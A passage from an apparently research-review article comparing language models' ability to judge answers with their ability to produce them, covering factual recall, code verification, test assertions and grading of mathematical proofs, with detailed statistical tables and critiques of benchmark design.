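GPT 5.4's balanced accuracy was 28 points above its score for producing facts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 18 points above. But every model's balanced accuracy was within about two points of the limit, except for GPT 5.4 Nano, which did worse. A model could therefore have scored about as well by recalling each value and comparing it with the candidate, as long as its mistakes never matched the false candidates. Such matches should be rare with numbers like these.

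The separate rates for true and false candidates suggest that the models were not recalling values and comparing them with the candidates. If GPT 5.4 had done so, it would have accepted about 45% of true candidates and rejected nearly all false ones. Instead it accepted far more of both. It seems to have recognised many values that it could not recall, but not precisely enough to tell them from similar ones. This helped on the 2013 basketball games, where it beat the limit, but its overall average shows that it fell short of the limit elsewhere.

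Davidson and colleagues also report that smaller models have wider gaps, but this does not mean that they are better judges. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest gap of the six, at 39 points, yet it produced no correct values and judged worse than a coin toss. Refusals lowered the production scores of the GPT models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes declined to produce an answer and scored zero when they did. No model declined to give a verdict, where even a guess is right half the time.

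Some verdicts depended little on remembering the event. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in such prompts often match the records they come from, and accepted the lottery numbers. In another, it reasoned that the numbers were probably made up as a test.

### How the false candidates change the gap

Suppose a model remembers only that the capital of France is a large European city, so it accepts "Paris" and "London" but rejects "Banana". Its balanced accuracy is 100% if all the false candidates are fruit and 50% if they are all large European cities. It can't name the capital in either case, so the choice of false candidates alone changes the gap between recognition and recall by 50 points.

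The false candidates in the training experiment were more like "Banana", and those in the tests on real events were more like "London". The S&P 500 often closes within 2% of its value on neighbouring days, so a model can't reject a false closing value from general knowledge of the period alone.

False candidates picked at random are usually too easy to reject. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give the example of asking whom someone is married to, where most of the about 8.2 billion people to choose from are obviously wrong. They recommend using wrong answers that the model itself produces, because these are more likely to be hard for it.

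Davidson and colleagues compared easier and harder false candidates directly, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. Some false candidates were songs picked at random from the top ten, and others were songs that held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting a song from a nearby week were about 40% lower than for a random song. At those odds, a model that rejects 80% of the random songs would reject only about 70% of those from nearby weeks. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks.

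The researchers see this as a trace of the multi-verse state, with the models still accepting last week's answer after the chart has changed. But Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with songs from later weeks, which are not outdated answers, as with songs from earlier ones. Confusing neighbouring weeks would explain this result equally well. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

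### Why earlier studies found no gap

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on open trivia questions, as they had expected. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had each model choose the best of several answers it had written. On trivia questions, this raised accuracy from 53.2% to 56.4% for the largest Llama 2 model but lowered it from 37.1% to 20.2% for the smallest.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models tested by Song and colleagues were already in the third regime, where judging and producing have both levelled off. This is hard to reconcile with how few questions those models answered correctly, between 6.5% and 41% for the Qwen-2 models. The explanation could still hold if each model knew some of the facts thoroughly and the rest not at all, but other studies have found many facts that models know only partly.

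In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Some questions followed the order of the source text and others reversed it. If the text states that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, asking where Oasis first played follows that order, while asking which band first played at the Boardwalk reverses it. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the text's order, but only 74% when the question reversed it. When models instead chose from four options of the same type, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and for nine models they were easier.

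This is good evidence that models can recognise facts they fail to recall. The wrong options were plausible, and the two kinds of question compared had the same format, so different scores for guessing cannot explain the result. Choosing among options is still easier than giving a verdict, because the model only has to rank them.

Calderon and colleagues compared GPT-5 with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning before answering reduced its difficulty with reversed questions from about 9 points to 2. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not help models produce facts, but they compared low effort with medium effort.

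Differences in definition account for more of the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues supply the true answer and ask whether the model accepts it. Song and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues measure how much a model improves by selecting from its own answers, which cannot help if none of them is right. Suppose a model knows half the facts in a test and always gives the same answer to the same question. Selecting from its answers gains nothing, however good its verdicts are. Under Davidson and colleagues' definition, even a model that judges only by recalling its own answer and comparing it with the candidate would have a balanced accuracy of 75% and a gap of 25 points, as long as its mistakes never match the false candidates.

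Gekhman and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on whether the true answer is among those being judged. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and trained a simple classifier to score the answers using the models' internal states. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong one when the researchers added it by hand. Choosing the highest-scored of the model's own answers raised accuracy by 12% relative to using its single most likely answer. If the models had produced the missing true answers, accuracy could have risen by a further 40%. The classifier used information inside the models that their verdicts may not reflect, so these figures do not measure how well the models themselves would judge.

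The wrong answers also differ, because a model's own mistakes are usually harder for it to reject than wrong answers supplied by researchers, as in the trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B in the previous section. Both differences make the gap smaller when a model selects from its own answers.

Davidson and colleagues did not test whether selecting from a model's own answers helps, but their partly trained models would suit such a test. Midway through the first phase, the models can judge the invented facts but produce almost none of them, so selection should add almost nothing.

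## Code and near-miss errors: reports that judging is harder than solving

Davidson and colleagues found that models could judge a fact before they could produce it. But *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reports that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, program synthesis (writing a program from a description) and problems with several steps.

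The paper reports that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones, which it calls "epistemic bias". They also fail to notice small errors in nearly correct solutions ("perturbation insensitivity"). Giving them explicit criteria ("rubric conditioning") improves their verdicts but only partly remedies these weaknesses.

### A bug one character long

Suppose the task is to count the scores that reach a pass mark, and the candidate is this Python function:

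```python
def count_passes(scores, mark):
    total = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score > mark:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A score equal to the mark is a pass, so the comparison should be `>=`. A verifier with an epistemic bias would nearly always accept the correct version, but would often accept the incorrect one too. Perturbation insensitivity would also hide this kind of error, because the two versions differ by a single character. A criterion such as "a score equal to the mark counts as a pass" would specify what the verifier should look for.

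Running the function on scores of 40, 50 and 60 with a mark of 50 reveals the bug, because it returns 1 instead of 2. The computer carries out each comparison exactly as written, whereas a model reading the code may go by what the function seems meant to do. But a test exposes the bug only if it includes a score equal to the mark. With scores of 40 and 60, the correct and faulty versions both return 1.

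Models still make errors when given explicit criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes leading models made when checking AI agents' work against written criteria. The models sometimes treated partial evidence as meeting a criterion in full, and sometimes added requirements of their own, such as specific wording. On coding tasks, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on average, which suggests that the errors came more from each model's habits than from the difficulty of the criteria.

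### When a lower verdict score means that judging is harder

On an even mix of right and wrong candidates, a verdict score below the solving score would be striking, because it would also be below the solve-and-compare baseline. That baseline is harder to apply to code, because two correct programs can look completely different, and comparing them means working out what each one does.

An uneven mix can produce the same result much more easily. Suppose a model solves 75% of problems, accepts 90% of correct candidates and rejects 50% of incorrect ones.

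| Correct candidates out of 100 | Verdict accuracy | Solving accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 86% | 75% |
| 50 | 70% | 75% |
| 20 | 58% | 75% |

The same model judges better than it solves on the first test and worse on the other two. Planting subtler errors would lower the verdict scores further without changing the solving score. A report that judging is harder therefore needs to state the mix of candidates and how close the wrong ones are to being right.

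*The Verification Horizon* also argues that checking has become harder than producing, but the difficulty it describes is in building a reliable check. Coding agents can now produce complex programs with relative ease, but any automatic check of those programs only approximates what people want. Building a reliable check can therefore be hard even if models give accurate verdicts on problems with a clear right answer.

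### Planted bugs in short programs

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six recent models 424 correct and 612 buggy programs in Python and Java, each with a written description of what it should do. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 94%. The share of correct programs rejected ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna.

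One of the bugs was in a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The function calls itself with smaller numbers until it reaches the answer, but the buggy version put the remainder in the wrong position. When asked to explain its verdict and propose a fix, Claude Haiku traced the calculation from 35 and 21 to 14 and 21 by reading the code, and found that the next call would repeat those two numbers, as a test run would have shown.

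Many of the rejections that had been scored as wrong turned out to be right. Farrag looked for inputs on which the rejected programs would fail, and found defects in dozens of programs that had been labeled correct. Some of the Java programs, for example, failed on numbers too large for their variable types. With corrected labels, the models rejected only 3.7% of correct programs, and balanced accuracy rose to about 98%. This accuracy may be slightly too high, because the search concentrated on programs the models had rejected, and finding defects in programs they accepted would lower it.

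The experiment repeated an earlier one by Jin and Chen, whose models had rejected 41.9% of the programs labelled correct and accepted 11.5% of those labelled buggy. Farrag's models rejected 14.9% and accepted 6.8% on the same programs with the same scoring. Balanced accuracy rose from about 73% to 89% before any labels were corrected. Some labels were wrong because the original software loaded a set of tests but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed those tests, including 252 from the buggy set.

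These results are evidence against a general inability to notice small errors, at least in short programs. However, the programs come from well-known public tests, so the models may have seen correct versions in training and noticed the differences. The experiment also has no score for solving the problems from scratch. The nearest equivalent is repair, which was harder for the models than recognising that a program was wrong. When they correctly rejected a buggy program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two most thorough sets of tests.

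The remaining errors were also mostly the reverse of an epistemic bias. Farrag cites a similar result by Mahmud for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Twelve recent models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, but eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that older models also underrated correct programs written by people. Ambiguous task descriptions explained 27% of the failures, and misread code 19%. When a description is ambiguous, a rejection may come from a reasonable reading of it rather than a failure of judgement.

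### Solving and judging scores for the same models

A direct comparison requires the same model to solve and judge the same problems. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write up to ten programs per problem and then judge their own programs with a single word, without running them. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use existing software libraries. Tests determined which programs were correct.

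The acceptance and rejection rates below follow from the overall figures Campos and colleagues report. The last column adjusts balanced accuracy for guessing. The solving score needs no adjustment, because a randomly guessed program almost never works.

| Model and test | Programs that passed | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Verdict score adjusted for guessing |
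|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 80% | 69% | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 82% | 35% | 58.3% | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 80.4% | 50% | 76% | 62.8% | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 55% | 68% | 61.7% | 0.23 |

With the adjustment, the verdict score is below the solving score in all four rows, compared with only one row without it, for gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench. The fairer scale therefore strengthens the claim that judging is harder than solving in these results. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b's verdicts were right about 55% of the time, while accepting every program would have been right 80% of the time.

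The conditions favoured solving, however. A model can work through a problem while it writes a program, but here it had to give each verdict in one word. This probably hurt gpt-oss-20b most, because it normally reasons before it answers. The researchers switched off its reasoning for the verdicts, partly because it would have taken about 1,100 tokens per program. The models were also judging their own mistakes, and verifiers tend to accept their own mistakes more readily than those of other models.

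The table only partly supports an epistemic bias. Qwen3-Coder accepted correct programs more reliably than it rejected incorrect ones, while gpt-oss-20b did the opposite.

Part of Qwen3-Coder's success came from identifying which problems it tends to get wrong. Campos and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" for different programs, using puzzles in Python, C++ and Java. The model gave a correct program a higher probability than an incorrect one about 76% of the time when the two could come from any of the problems, but only 63% of the time when both were attempts at the same problem. Attempts at the same problem are usually more alike, so comparing them is a harder test of whether the model can detect errors in a program.

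### Writing a test and judging one

Programmers check code with assertions, statements about what a program should return. For the function above, one assertion is that it returns 2 when the scores are 40, 50 and 60 and the mark is 50. Researchers also call an assertion a *test oracle*.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) compared writing assertions with judging them, using code from 24 Java projects. In one task a model completed a test by writing an assertion, and in the other it gave a one-word verdict on an existing assertion. The figures below are for correct code, with prompts that included the surrounding code and its documentation.

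| Model | Written assertions that passed | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.9% | 68.2% |
| Codestral | 69.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 53.6% |

All four models did better at writing assertions than at judging them, even though guessing can get half the verdicts right. But a model writing an assertion can choose an easy one, such as that the result is not negative, and any assertion that passed counted as correct. A model judging assertions has to assess whichever ones it is given. The wrong assertions were failed attempts from the writing task, so many were probably plausible mistakes.

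To check whether the models were writing only trivial assertions, Konstantinou and colleagues planted bugs in the code and counted how many the assertions caught. The models' assertions caught 18–21% of the bugs, about the same as the 17–20% caught by assertions from EvoSuite, an established program for generating tests.

Some wrong verdicts came from models interpreting "correct" differently than the task intended. One model rejected a true assertion because it "simply checks if the result is 1", which the model considered too little for a meaningful test. A clearer instruction might have prevented such errors.

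Newer models may also narrow the gap. GPT-5-mini accepted 92.5% of correct assertions, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o-mini. But when the code contained a planted bug, GPT-5-mini accepted only 65.4% of the correct assertions. It seems to have judged them partly by what the code did rather than by what the code was supposed to do.

In *Coding Triangle* (2025), QwQ-32B correctly judged up to 90% of a set of official test cases, but every case in that set was correct. On test cases written by models, most of the wrong verdicts came from accepting incorrect cases.

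### Judging one answer and listing them all

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found judging much easier for models than producing answers, but the models had to produce every acceptable answer, not just one. In one experiment they gave a model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

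Solving normally requires only one acceptable answer, so this does not show that judging is easier than solving. A further experiment with the same rules gave the opposite result. When the researchers asked for a short program that applies the rule, even the smallest model's programs had an F1 score of 0.999, compared with 0.60 when the model judged the words itself. The prompt stated the rule, so the model only had to translate it into code, which the computer then applied without mistakes.

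The researchers also compared judging programs with writing full sets of tests for them. Models judged 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs, and the researchers ran the models' tests on the same programs. The four Qwen2.5 models had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 for their verdicts, but their tests accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs.

The verdict scores look better than they are, because accepting every program in this mix would give an F1 score of 0.78, which is higher than the scores of the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters. The largest model was still better at judging than at writing tests. Its F1 score of 0.895 implies a balanced accuracy of about 80% or more, while its tests reached 69%. For the model with 14 billion parameters, an F1 score of 0.742 could mean a balanced accuracy anywhere between 47% and 79%. Its tests reached 63%, so it may have been better or worse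 at judging than at writing tests.

Chen and colleagues consider their findings compatible with those of Konstantinou and colleagues, because writing a single assertion is much easier than defining everything that counts as correct. For example, if a model gets 77% of its assertions right and its errors are independent, all the assertions in a set of five will be right only 27% of the time, and one wrong assertion makes the whole set reject a correct program. The same skill at writing assertions can therefore look better or worse than judging, depending on how many assertions the task requires.

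Some of the tests failed because the model had invented a requirement. For a function that separates groups of brackets, it wrote tests that expected an error message for badly formed input, which was not in the task description. Many others had a sensible input but the wrong expected result. When the researchers replaced these results with a correct program's output, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's test sets that the correct program passed rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired tests still caught about 95% of the incorrect programs, so the model had mostly chosen good inputs and then miscalculated what the program should return.

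## Judging mathematical proofs

Computers can test a program by running it, but not a proof written in ordinary language. A proof also has no final answer to compare with a reference answer, and two correct proofs of a theorem can use entirely different arguments. Experimenters therefore usually rely on experts to decide which proofs are correct.

In July 2026, *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both proving and judging on university mathematics. The proving test has 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) did best, scoring 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. The judging test has 888 model-written proofs labelled by experts with PhD-level training. The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution.

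The 888 proofs are harder to judge than a random sample would be. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, judged each proof several times, and the researchers kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The experts also saw models' assessments of the proofs and were told not to trust them by default.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

A *fatal error* breaks the whole argument, such as proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement. A *recoverable error* is a local fault that a small correction would repair, such as a slip in notation or a missing routine justification. The first fault in a proof is often a slip that does not matter, so the experts read each proof to the end and recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it.

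One proof in the test contains both a fatal error and a recoverable one. The task is to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. The proof shows that a curve with the shortest perimeter would have to be a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. This error is fatal. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because any whole number n above 1 is smaller than n² and so cannot be the largest, which leaves only 1. The proof also confuses two sign conventions in an earlier step, which is a recoverable error.

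For scoring, a proof counts as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so a verifier loses credit for accepting a sound argument with a harmless slip.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The verifier lists the errors it finds, and an empty list counts as acceptance. Kong and colleagues score each judgement in two ways. The first score counts only the verdict. For the second, gpt-oss-120b compares the verifier's list of errors with the experts' notes, and a correct rejection gets one of three amounts of credit.

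| What the verifier's objections contain | Credit |
|---|---|
| All the relevant errors, and no serious false objections | 1 |
| The first fatal error, but with smaller errors missing or a few minor false objections | 0.75 |
| Mostly wrong objections, or real ones that miss the first fatal error | 0.5 |

Accepting a correct proof requires no reason, so TPR is the same under both scores. TNR is lower when the reason for rejecting a proof also counts. It fell from 73.3% to 55.1% for GPT-5.5-xhigh, and by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the models.

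The fall was smaller than it would otherwise have been because a rejection for the wrong reason keeps half its credit. Even if all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's rejections had been for the wrong reason, its score would have fallen only to 36.7%. Given its actual score, the model could have found the main error in anywhere from 37% to 73% of the incorrect proofs.

Any score that counts only verdicts can hide this problem. GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 21% of correct proofs. If it raises unfounded objections just as often against incorrect proofs whose real errors it has missed, it would need to find real errors in only 66% of incorrect proofs to reach a TNR of 73%. Rejecting an incorrect proof for an unfounded reason does no harm if the verdicts only filter out bad proofs, but it matters if someone uses the objections to repair a proof or takes the score as evidence that the model understands what is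 wrong.

*Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, provides separate evidence. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for proofs or other open-ended answers. Human annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A verifier also labels every step and rejects the solution if it marks any step as wrong, so its labels give both a verdict and the position of the first error. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

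| Verifier (October 2025) | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions in which it found the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 24.1% |

GPT-5 rejected nearly all the flawed solutions but got the location of the first error wrong in about a quarter of them. Some of these rejections may still have been for a good reason, since a verifier that misses the first error can find a real one later in the solution.

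### Too strict and too lenient

Kong and colleagues' verifiers made different kinds of mistakes. When only verdicts counted, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 78.9% of correct proofs (TPR) and rejected 73.3% of incorrect ones (TNR), while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of correct proofs but rejected only 37.9% of incorrect ones. If half the proofs are correct, 75% of those GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts will be correct, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8.

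The researchers examined the mistakes of two verifiers in detail. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 correct proofs, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict, for example by rejecting a proof for skipping steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 correct proofs, but it accepted 251 incorrect ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5-xhigh.

GPT-5.5-xhigh also accepted 112 incorrect proofs, of which 51 contained an inadequately justified logical leap and 14 left out a necessary part of the argument. It was therefore too strict about detail in some proofs and too lenient in others. Making it more lenient on all proofs would correct some wrongful rejections but add wrongful acceptances.

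Kong and colleagues note that GPT-5.5-xhigh rarely left its own proofs incomplete, and conclude that a model that avoids an error when writing may still miss it when judging. The counts do not establish this, because they leave out how many incomplete proofs the model correctly rejected.

The test's rules account for some of the correct proofs rejected and some of the incorrect proofs accepted. Verifiers are instructed to judge conservatively when a step lacks justification, and a single objection counts as a rejection. In 11 of the 112 incorrect proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, the error was classified as a wrong reference to an earlier step. The mathematical statement itself was correct, and many readers would forgive such an error.

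Experts also disagree about how much a proof has to explain. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The paper also cites a figure that human graders agree about 90% of the time when they mark competition solutions simply right or wrong. A verifier that agreed with one grader much more often than that might be reproducing the grader's habits.

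### Training a verifier on experts' notes

Hiring experts to mark every new proof would be expensive, so Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B to do it. They used about 2,000 labelled proofs and reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how well the model's objections matched the experts' notes. The table shows verdict-only scores on 94 proofs kept out of training. In rows three to six, each version adds to the one before it.

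| Verifier (July 2026) | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Trained with rewards for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Trained with rewards for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| More labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
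| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised TNR by about 5 points, even though this table counts only verdicts. The largest gain came from adding repaired proofs to the training data. Most of the labelled proofs contained errors, so training on them made the model too quick to reject proofs. To balance the data, the researchers had models correct flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 corrected proofs that passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5.

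With only 94 proofs, small differences in the table are unreliable. If half of the proofs are correct, a single proof changes TPR by about 2 points. The trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5-xhigh may come partly from seeing a reference solution, which the models in the main judging test do not see.

### Requiring every pass to accept

The last version judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes do. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (November 2025) examined this kind of rule, under which one reported error is enough to reject a proof. As *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) explains, extra passes can add objections but never remove them. Extra passes therefore cannot lower TNR or raise TPR.

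Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof leads to more correct proofs being rejected when the passes often disagree. Without this rule, the trained verifier accepted 81.4% of correct proofs. If the passes were independent, all eight would accept a correct proof only 0.814⁸ = 19% of the time. In fact, all eight accepted 79.4% of correct proofs, so the verifier nearly always gave a correct proof the same verdict each time.

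This consistency also limits the benefit. The verifier accepted 23% of incorrect proofs on a single pass and 15% on all eight passes, so about two-thirds of its wrongful acceptances were repeated every time. *Hard2Verify* found a similar limit with majority votes, where combining up to 16 quick judgements from gpt-oss-20B hardly changed the model's balanced F1 on single steps.

Different models might be expected to share fewer mistakes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) combined three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, to judge the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad problems with candidate proofs and human marks. The models saw a reference solution, which verifiers in the strict sense do not. The TNR and balanced accuracy below are calculated from the results Grayzel published in August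 2026.

| Rule for accepting a proof | TPR | TNR | Precision | Agreement with human verdicts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three models accept | 91% | 84% | 74% | 86.3% | 87% |
| All three models accept | 78% | 93% | 86% | 87.9% | 85% |

Requiring all three to accept gave slightly higher agreement but lower balanced accuracy, because two-thirds of the proofs had failed and agreement gives more weight to the more common class. Grayzel recommends unanimity when accepting a wrong proof would have serious consequences.

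The three models still shared many mistakes. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 3 of the 659 failing proofs, but in fact all three accepted about 45. Some of these may have been borderline, since a proof needed 6 of the 7 marks to pass.

Stricter grading procedures do not always improve overall accuracy. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (October 2026) describes one that cut wrongful acceptances of ordinary-language proofs by a factor of up to 2.5 but increased wrongful rejections, and overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

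### Do better provers judge proofs better?

Kong and colleagues compared proving and judging on 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both of their tests. Eleven models, counting GPT-5.5 at two reasoning settings as two, tried to prove them and judged 91 candidate proofs. TNR here is the version that also scores reasons.

| Model (July 2026) | Proving score | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
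| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% | 58.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5% |

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Across all eleven models, proving ability had a correlation of 0.784 with TNR, −0.492 with TPR and 0.214 with balanced F1. Better provers tended to catch more errors but also to reject more correct proofs. Kong and colleagues conclude that proving ability does not reliably predict overall judging ability.

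These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few models. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.3 to 0.95 for TNR, −0.85 to 0.2 for TPR and −0.5 to 0.7 for balanced F1. Recomputing the correlations without a few of the models shows which results depend on those models.

| Correlation of proving with | All eleven | Without GPT-5.5 | Without the two weakest provers |
|---|---|---|---|
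| TNR | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| TPR | −0.49 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.21 | 0.61 | −0.44 |

Only the relation with TNR is robust. The negative relation with TPR comes almost entirely from GPT-5.5's strictness. The correlation with balanced F1 can be clearly positive or clearly negative depending on which two entries are missing, so 0.214 is weak evidence that proving and judging are unrelated.

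The published rates are consistent with a set of 23 correct and 68 incorrect proofs, each judged four times. With so few correct proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh's TPR of 53% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Selecting proofs that were hard for Intern-S2-Preview-35B to judge may also have changed the ranking, because removing the clear cases gives a model's strictness more influence on its score.

The proving scores are uncertain too, because the trained verifier assigned them. At its error rates on the 94 proofs, a true difference of 40 points between two provers would appear as about 26 points. This would not change their order if the error rates were the same for every prover, but Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also helped approve the repaired proofs used in training, so the verifier may favour proofs in their style.

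*Hard2Verify* supports the link between mathematical ability and catching errors. Among the general language models tested, the weaker ones accepted almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, accepted 98% of correct steps but rejected only 10% of incorrect ones. GPT-5, the strongest, rejected 79% of incorrect steps and still accepted 94% of correct ones, so a strong model can catch errors without being too strict.

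Training experiments can test whether better solving causes better judging. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems with final answers. Its solving accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its balanced accuracy in judging the IMO-GradingBench proofs fell from 53.8% to 52.4%. Training the same model to judge proofs raised its balanced accuracy to 66.4%. Training to find final answers may teach a model little about what a proof needs, so training on proof writing could have a different effect.

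### Counting steps instead of whole proofs

*Hard2Verify* concludes that judging tends to be easier than solving, because models correctly judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions than they had correctly written.

This result depends on how the test labels steps. Any step that relies on an earlier error counts as wrong, even if its own reasoning is valid. If a ten-step solution has its first error in step 4 and every later step depends on that step, only three of the ten steps count as correct.

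| Verifier's labels | Steps judged correctly | Verdict on the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 3 of 10 | Wrong |
| Rejects every step | 7 of 10 | Right |
| Rejects from step 7 onwards | 7 of 10 | Right |
| Rejects from step 4 onwards | 10 of 10 | Right |

Three of these four verifiers score higher on judging than the model did on solving, including one that rejects everything and one that misses the mistake. A single error early in a solution leaves a low solving score that is easy to beat. The comparison would be more informative if it reported separately how often correct steps were accepted and how often incorrect steps were rejected, for each model's own solutions at each level of difficulty.

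Using whole solutions would not by itself make the comparison fairer. Only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 correct solutions in 72 attempts. A verifier that rejected all 72 would be right 94% of the time, while the model's solving accuracy was 6%.

The same verifier can also look lenient when scored on steps and strict when scored on whole solutions. GPT-5 accepted 94% of correct steps and rejected 79% of wrong ones, but it accepted 86% of correct solutions and rejected 94% of flawed ones. One false objection is enough to reject a correct solution, while a flawed solution usually has several wrong steps, and the verifier needs to catch only one.

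*Hard2Verify* compares each model's judging with its own solving, while Kong and colleagues compare models with one another, so their findings do not contradict each other. Every model could judge proofs better than it writes them even if the best provers were not the best judges.

### Results for newer models

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four newer models on *Hard2Verify*'s whole solutions and on IMO-GradingBench. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the original *Hard2Verify* results for comparison.

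| Model | Date of result | *Hard2Verify*, whole solutions | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 89.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 85.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | October 2025 | 78.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | 85.5% | 83.2% |
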